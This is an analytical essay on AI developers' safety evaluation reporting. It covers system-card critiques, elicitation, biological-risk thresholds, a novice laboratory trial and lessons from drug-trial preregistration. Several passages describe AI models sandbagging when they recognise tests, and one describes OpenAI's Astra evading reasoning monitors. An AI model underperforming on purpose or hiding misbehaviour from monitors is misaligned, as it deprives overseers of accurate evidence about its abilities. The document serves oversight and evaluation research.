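Simula's researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how well each company reports its results. They did not test any models. One of their main findings is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on internal test software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

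The complaint that Anthropic reported regressions quietly is about half right. Anthropic published UK AISI's conclusions at length, including the critical ones, and listed the prefill weakness among its key findings on alignment. The card's opening summary mentions regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but not the prefill result. The launch post mentions neither, only that misaligned behaviour was low.

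Whether the handling of self-harm risks got worse depends on the product. In long conversations without Anthropic's standard instructions, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Mythos Preview 70%. The margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so the gap could be due to chance, although Anthropic's own reviewers also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds the instructions, Fable 5 scored 96% and Opus 4.8 scored 85%. Simula's statement that the ability to handle self-harm risks has declined fits the model without those instructions, which other companies build on, but the ability appears to have improved for people using Anthropic's own app.

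Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic changed this two days after launch. Such requests now go to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps notify users of the switch.

Simula found these problems beyond Anthropic, including the regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and results across the industry that outsiders could not reproduce. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compare with rivals' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data.

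OpenAI was more direct about bad news in its *Safety overview* for Astra. The fifth of its seven main points is that the model's "monitorability" has decreased since Sol, meaning that its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Fast Company Middle East mentioned the problem just below its headline.

This decrease also weakens part of the evidence that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model. Astra received half as many flags as Sol in the simulation of internal tasks, but if the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, some of the difference may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI says it found the evasion largely in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect may be small. The honeypot result is probably more reliable evidence, provided OpenAI judged it by the model's actions.

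## When a low score is the favourable result

A dangerous-capability evaluation is reassuring when the model fails it. Almost anything that goes wrong in the test therefore makes the model look safer. A missing software tool, a badly formatted answer or a refusal can all look like a lack of ability.

Developers use the results to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold in their safety policies, which would call for stronger safeguards. "Threshold not reached" is a conclusion rather than a measurement, and it depends on four steps:

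| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the model's full ability | Testers gave the model poor tools or a single attempt, or the model refused or held back |
| The test resembles the dangerous work | The test covers knowledge, but the real obstacle is laboratory skill |
| The score is low by a relevant comparison | The developer gives no human baseline, or compares the model with top experts when the worry is about beginners |
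| The threshold marks the point where serious danger begins | The developer does not explain the threshold, or changes it after seeing results |

A low score is most convincing on a test that is much easier than the real task. A model that fails textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that a high score on the same test is hard to interpret. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer has to argue that a high score does not mean the model is dangerous. Several developers were already in that position with biology in 2025.

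### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Two of his three examples show how much a score can depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. On one set of hacking tests, a Meta model's score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, but the independent evaluator METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why.

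The third example is Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt per task, and later recalculated it as about 0.72, based on several attempts. Allowing repeated attempts can raise a score this much without any change in the model. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, there is a 73% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed.

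Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass 65% of tasks on average. By the time of the review, both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models one attempt at AI research tasks. Allowing several attempts is the better measure when a user can easily recognise the best result, for example by running a program. One attempt may be closer to reality for a beginner in a laboratory, who can't tell a good protocol from a bad one.

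Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how often it does. He also says that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was right, but its test could not support it, because the model's 5% score was the result of poor elicitation.

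### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies rarely explained why their results, which were often high, indicated safety. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model neared the top of the scale on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say what result would have put it over the threshold. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, yet the company concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them.

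Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of weapons-related science, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe.

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison is weak support because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that scores on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, had become too high to rule out danger. It used the benchmark again for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

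Ho and Berg examined biological-risk testing at eight developers and found similar gaps. Public question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had reached the top of the scale on most of these benchmarks. The developers gave so few details about their other tests that outsiders could not tell what those tests measured. Ho and Berg found no published evidence that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any such tests.

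One of Anthropic's thresholds may have been impossible to reach. In a trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set the level of "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the AI-assisted group would have needed 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold. Ho and Berg allow that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic did not state its range. A stronger control group lowers that maximum. If the internet group had scored 50%, AI could at most have doubled its performance.

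Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not rule it out either, so Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4. They also considered sceptics' objections that making a weapon requires hands-on skill and laboratory access. Written tests measure little of either, and Ho and Berg suggested that answering the sceptics would require trials in real laboratories.

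### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

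Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

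| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with good attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05, so the trial found no significant difference in the main outcome.

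The result does not rule out an effect from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the rate without AI was only 6.6%. They calculate that, at this rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

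The result still shows that, in this setting, mid-2025 models did not get a quarter of beginners through the core tasks. The 95% interval for the AI group's own completion rate is about 2% to 13%, well below the planned 40% and also below the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 steps and finished cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

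A developer could truthfully report no significant benefit by quoting only the first row of the table, while someone who wanted to raise the alarm could quote the last row and report that AI made success 28% more likely. The last row leaves out people who attended too few sessions, and it is one of several secondary results that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their abstract gives the main outcome first, then the less reassuring results.

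After the experiment, the researchers also lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had been able to give participants only small amounts of material. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

Elicitation was also a problem in this trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the researchers also made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some tasks. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for frontier models, and the models have since improved greatly.

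### What the 2026 system cards added

By September 2026, Anthropic was answering many of the earlier complaints. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but not CB-2.

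The card gives a benchmark of "notable capability" for each automated test. The first three tests in the table concern CB-1, and the last two concern CB-2.

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | All criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
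| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the benchmark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | A specialised protein model | Better than that model |

Mythos 5.1 passed four of the five, but Anthropic describes the two CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A model that fails them is almost certainly below the threshold, but one that passes may still be below it. The decision therefore rested on human judgement. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings in ways only an expert would notice.

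Some of those weaknesses may have come from the version tested. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse harmful requests, which would have lowered its scores, so Anthropic mostly gave the experts an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse them. Anthropic suspects that this version was also somewhat worse in the areas where it considered the model's weaknesses disqualifying. It says it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but that the possible difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

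An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2 but objects that this conclusion relied heavily on so few people. Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it comparable to help from a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic's card for the model also discloses no outside check of the chemical and biological assessment.

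The reviewers also question whether the RNA test elicited the model's full ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources, based on specialists' pay of $150 to $250 an hour, but those prices give a ratio of 6 to 15. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The earlier reports may explain part of the improvement, but it suggests that the standard budget did not show the model's full ability.

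The card reports that the model made eight attempts. Anthropic compared the model's average with the human scores, but one of the eight attempts beat the best of the 57 people at prediction. The average fairly measures typical performance, but an attacker who could tell which attempt was best would care more about the highest score.

OpenAI has also added new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in its training data, but 21 results are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model were right about 14 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%. Another test only simulates laboratory work, so it doesn't settle the question of hands-on skill.

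### The higher biology threshold and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a new definition of the CB-2 threshold among the changes since the February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help such people without meeting the new definition. Those models might have crossed the old threshold.

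The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that other scenarios will be ignored. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he predicts that developers will change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer them to keep to thresholds they set in advance, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount a result.

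The next decision came in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

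If the two exercises were comparable, the estimated time saved rose by more than three-quarters from one model to the other, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if feasibility matters most. However, the teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic said were not necessarily due to the model's ability. A well-funded attacker with more than 16 hours might fix such problems, so the feasibility scores could understate what the model can do.

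Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He sees a series of modest improvements, each too small to trigger the threshold, and expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance", though he considers it unlikely that this model has crossed the line. The danger could also rise between releases, because better tools and prompts can make an existing model more useful. In the September card, Anthropic said that better tools and prompts partly corrected Mythos 5.1's failings, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

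### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it held back every time, more attempts or better tools would not reveal its full ability. Anthropic says in the August report that its misalignment assessment is limited because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, partly because they are poor at complex reasoning they don't write out. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model good at concealment might also recognise. He expects developers to catch deliberate sandbagging over time. He is less confident that they would notice a model that simply makes less effort on some tasks, which he believes already happens to some extent.

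### Hazardous details, lower bounds and precautions

Ho and Berg accept that some details of biological tests could help an attacker, but doubt that this explains everything missing from the cards. The STREAM reporting standard also covers the range of possible scores and the adequacy of the elicitation, and this information would be of little use to anyone building a weapon.

Some developers warn that their scores are lower bounds, as OpenAI did in its o1 system card. The warning is honest, but it weakens any argument that a low score shows a model is safe. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a capability threshold, but not that it remains below one.

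The best reply is to apply safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It also extended its restrictions on biology research for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it had concluded neither reached CB-2. These decisions count against Stein-Perlman's prediction, made under the forum copy of his review, that test results would have little effect on companies' safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable, the public version, has strong biology safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

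The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery of this gap made it more likely that similar ones existed elsewhere.

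## Fixing the measure before the result is known: lessons from drug trials

A developer that picks its main measure after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Their main remedy is preregistration, which means publicly recording what they will measure, and how, before they know the results. Drug trials are a good test of this remedy because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often holds both the original plan and the full data, so outsiders can compare what a company planned and found with what it published.

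Publication bias arises when favourable results reach journals more often than unfavourable ones. Outcome switching happens within a single trial. A trial normally has a primary outcome, which is the measure researchers agree in advance to judge the treatment by, and several secondary ones. Outcome switching means replacing the planned outcome with one that came out better, without saying so. Chance alone creates opportunities for outcome switching. If a trial of a useless drug measures 12 independent outcomes, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%.

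### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. Before each trial it submits a protocol, or detailed plan, and afterwards it submits the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews to check the published record. For each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, they noted whether the FDA had judged the trial positive on its planned primary outcome, then looked for a matching journal article.

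| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journals reported 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA presented some other, favourable result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine of them omitted the planned outcome.

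Turner and colleagues also calculated how far the drugs outperformed a placebo, in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37, so leaving out unpublished trials accounts for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the way authors reported the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

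The drugs did work better than a placebo on average, but the journals overstated how well and how reliably they worked. The study can't show whether companies held back the bad results or journals turned them down.

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journal articles accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others (47%), compared with four of 37 such trials (11%) for the older drugs. (The original paper counted three of 36.) The gap between the journals' average effect and the FDA's halved, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and it vanished when the researchers included only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

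The eight poorly reported trials covered only two of the four drugs, and five were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone. With so few drugs, the improvement may partly reflect which companies were in the sample. Reporting may also have improved for reasons other than new rules, since lawsuits and bad publicity had drawn attention to antidepressants in particular.

### Celecoxib and the six-month cut-off

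The arthritis drug celecoxib (Celebrex) belongs to a class of painkillers that companies hoped would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older ones. Its manufacturer, Pharmacia, funded the CLASS study to test this. *Gastrointestinal toxicity with Celecoxib vs nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Silverstein, Faich and colleagues, 2000) reported six-month results from about 8,000 patients and concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers and ulcer complications, counted together, than the older painkillers.

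The FDA's files told outsiders what the company had originally planned. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared that plan with the article:

| Choice | Original plan | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Two trials, one against ibuprofen and one against diclofenac | One trial against both older drugs |
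| Length | Up to 15 months and 12 months | First six months |
| Main outcome | Serious ulcer complications, such as bleeding | Complications, and ulcers with symptoms |
| Evidence needed to claim a benefit | A significant difference from the older drugs combined and from each one separately | A significant difference from the older drugs combined |

Even at six months, celecoxib did not significantly reduce serious complications, the planned outcome. The annual rate was 0.76% with celecoxib and 1.45% with the older drugs, a relative reduction of 48% (P = 0.09). Adding ulcers with symptoms raised the rates to 2.08% and 3.54%. The relative reduction was then smaller, at 41%, but significant (P = 0.02) because there were more cases. Over the full length of the trials, the groups had similar numbers of serious complications, and almost all of those in the second half occurred in people taking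 celecoxib.

Silverstein and colleagues defended their article's cut-off by arguing that high-risk patients had dropped out of the comparison groups later in the trials, making the later data misleading. Jüni and colleagues replied that withdrawals had risen gradually, with no jump after six months. Only 57% of patients took their treatment for the full six months, so dropouts could have distorted the published results too.

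The authors submitted the article without mentioning the full results or reporting them to the journal, although the results were available by then. Buyers then ordered about 30,000 reprints. In late 2001, most of 58 doctors at an arthritis workshop had not realised that the study was seriously biased. Pharmacia had a good plan, but readers who never saw it could not use it to spot the bias.

VIGOR, a study of a similar drug, rofecoxib (Vioxx), shows the danger of choosing a narrow outcome. It found fewer serious ulcers with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller, and the FDA's data confirmed this. But the Therapeutics Initiative's *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002) used those data to compare all serious harms. Compared with naproxen, rofecoxib reduced the share of patients with complicated ulcers by 0.5 percentage points but raised the share with other serious problems by 1.9 points.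 Heart attacks were nearly five times as common. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the published article attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it reports a block rate without the rate of false refusals.

### Registration and its effect on results

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registrations then rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many US trials. Even so, *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that researchers had registered only about half of the trials published in 2015, up from a quarter in 2005.

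*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

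Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had still been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. However, routine heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. The funding institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the change.

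The dates in their tables are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began receiving funding before the registry opened in 2000, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration may still have stopped those researchers from changing the outcome measure at the end, but this is not a clean comparison of trials with and without a public plan from the start.

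Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the two for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

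By this standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. That figure includes minor lapses, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each change favoured the treatment. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome entirely, which is a more serious failure.

Goldacre's team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that an advance plan is "not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that their original outcome was a poor one. That is a reasonable defence of changing a plan, but not of hiding the change, and the team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported whenever the researchers disclosed it. The *New England Journal* suggested that interested readers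 could compare the documents themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial.

### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, is a checklist of what authors should include in an article about a randomised trial. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Authors should give the date of registration, say where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan, and explain any important change made after the trial began. They should also explain how they chose the number of participants and describe any rules for stopping early.

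For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a stroke, a trial report should give each group's result and both the absolute and the relative effect. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to give the two failure rates when it announced "6x fewer failures".

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT. The checklist may not have caused the difference, because such journals may attract more careful authors. A journal can also endorse CONSORT without enforcing it. CONSORT listed all five journals in the COMPare project as endorsers, but the *New England Journal* told the team that it had never required authors to comply.

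### Compulsory results and access to the full data

The 2007 law also requires companies and researchers to post summary results for many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law applied. Sponsors, the organisations responsible for the trials, posted results for 10% of the earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 17 were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. The same was true of one of the six later trials without a positive result, though that is a very small sample.

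Compliance can be much worse when the law doesn't require reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about nine in ten of the universities' overdue or reported trials had no results on the US registry. By the tracker's count, the US law covered only four of the trials without results. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, so the figure measures only whether they were posted on the registry.

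Enforcement of the law is also weak. According to Turner and colleagues, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in potential fines by 2022. The FDA does not publicly track compliance, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford maintains a public list of late trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The agency does sometimes act. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

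The FDA's files are the strongest protection, because a company cannot easily hide a trial or change its outcome when the regulator already has the plan. The public benefits only if it can see these files. For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, Turner's team relied on paper copies of reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The FDA now publishes letters explaining why it has not approved certain drugs, but RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reported a lawyer's argument that publishing them breaks the agency's own rules.

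### What a registered safety evaluation would record

An AI developer could register a safety test in much the same way. The table gives an invented example, a test of whether an AI agent resists prompt injection.

| Item | Example of an entry | Choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release candidate, with the safeguards customers will get | Testing a stand-in and leaving that out of the headline |
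| Test set | 300 new attack scenarios from an outside firm | Dropping the categories with the worst results |
| Main measure | The share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Switching to the lower rate per attempt |
| Baseline | The model now on sale, at the same settings | Comparing with an older, weaker model |
| Stopping rule | Run every scenario once and report all runs | Repeating the test until the result looks good |
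| Threshold | Release only if the 95% upper bound is below 2% | Deciding afterwards what counts as safe |

If the scenarios in this example are independent, the model can fail in at most one of the 300 and still meet the threshold. One failure puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.6%, and two put it at about 2.1%.

The stopping rule, which determines when testing ends, matters as much as the threshold. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and a developer tests 100 at a time. A single test has a 13% chance of finding no successful attacks. If the developer runs up to ten such tests, it has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could then publish without mentioning the others. This is publication bias within one company, and a public record of each planned test would expose it.

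*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds two useful items: the categories of harm and the lowest failure rate the test should be able to detect. The second would stop a developer from presenting a lack of failures in a very small test as reassuring.

### Preregistration in AI research so far

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The paper is a partial exception. It studies how safety results change with the software surrounding a model, and lists 29 preregistered dimensions of the analysis, though the choices the researchers made did not match that list one to one. They found that the scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it.

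Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial of AI help for novices, so readers can tell which of the trial's conflicting results the researchers had planned to rely on.

Other AI researchers have used the method outside safety. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their data, 11 configurations and rules for excluding results on 25 March 2026. They also set rules for which future models would qualify, and later ran the same tests on six of them. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, fixed its test data, scoring and stopping rules in advance. The researchers also limited how often they could modify the system and recorded every failed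 attempt.

None of these is a developer's test of its own model before release. Anthropic's danger thresholds come closer, because the company publishes them before it tests later models. It also disclosed that it had reworded its higher biology threshold, much as researchers following CONSORT disclose a changed outcome. But a developer that publishes a threshold can still choose the tests and decide how to weigh the results.

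Several proposals would make preregistration more common. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI conferences and journals should require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that conferences and journals at least ask authors to justify not preregistering, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether the designers of a test registered their plans before building it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a forthcoming protocol, PREP-eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Journal requirements would have limited reach because developers publish most safety figures on their own websites.

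### Objections to registering AI safety tests

Models change much faster than drugs. A developer may produce several versions in the weeks before a release, so a plan tied to one version could be out of date before the test begins. But the p-hacking study shows that researchers can register a rule for choosing future models rather than naming a specific one. A developer could commit to testing whichever version it intends to release, and to repeating the test if it changes the model afterwards. It could still run as many informal tests as it liked during development, provided it did not present one of them as the planned result.

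Publishing a test in advance would also let developers train on it and attackers learn from it. The plan can be public while the questions stay secret. A developer or outside tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and reveal the questions later to prove they are unchanged. To prevent a developer from training on the questions, an independent body would have to hold them, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends. This costs more, because testers need new questions once a developer has seen the old ones.

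Red-teaming differs from a drug trial because attackers adapt and an ulcer does not. If red-teamers had to list all their attacks in advance, they would miss the ones they could only discover by experimenting. A preregistered plan should therefore leave testers free to invent attacks, but fix their time, tools and access. It should also define what counts as a successful attack, which can keep the developer from redefining success later. The result would still apply only to attackers with similar skills and resources, and it would not show which new jailbreaks might emerge.

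Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. For a developer racing a competitor, even a few days may matter. But a developer has to make most of the decisions in the table before running the test anyway, so writing them down should add little time. A harder problem is that a developer could register an easy test, pass it and advertise that it had kept to its plan, so outsiders would need to judge the plan as well as check that the developer followed it.

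The most serious objection is that no AI regulator holds files like the FDA's, which contain the plan and raw data for every important test. A voluntary registry would reveal unreported tests only if developers had registered them. Developers could send their plans and results to an outside evaluator before each release, so that someone could at least compare them with the announcement. Experience in medicine suggests that many would not do so unless a law or a customer they depended on required it.

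## What a safety report must state to be checkable

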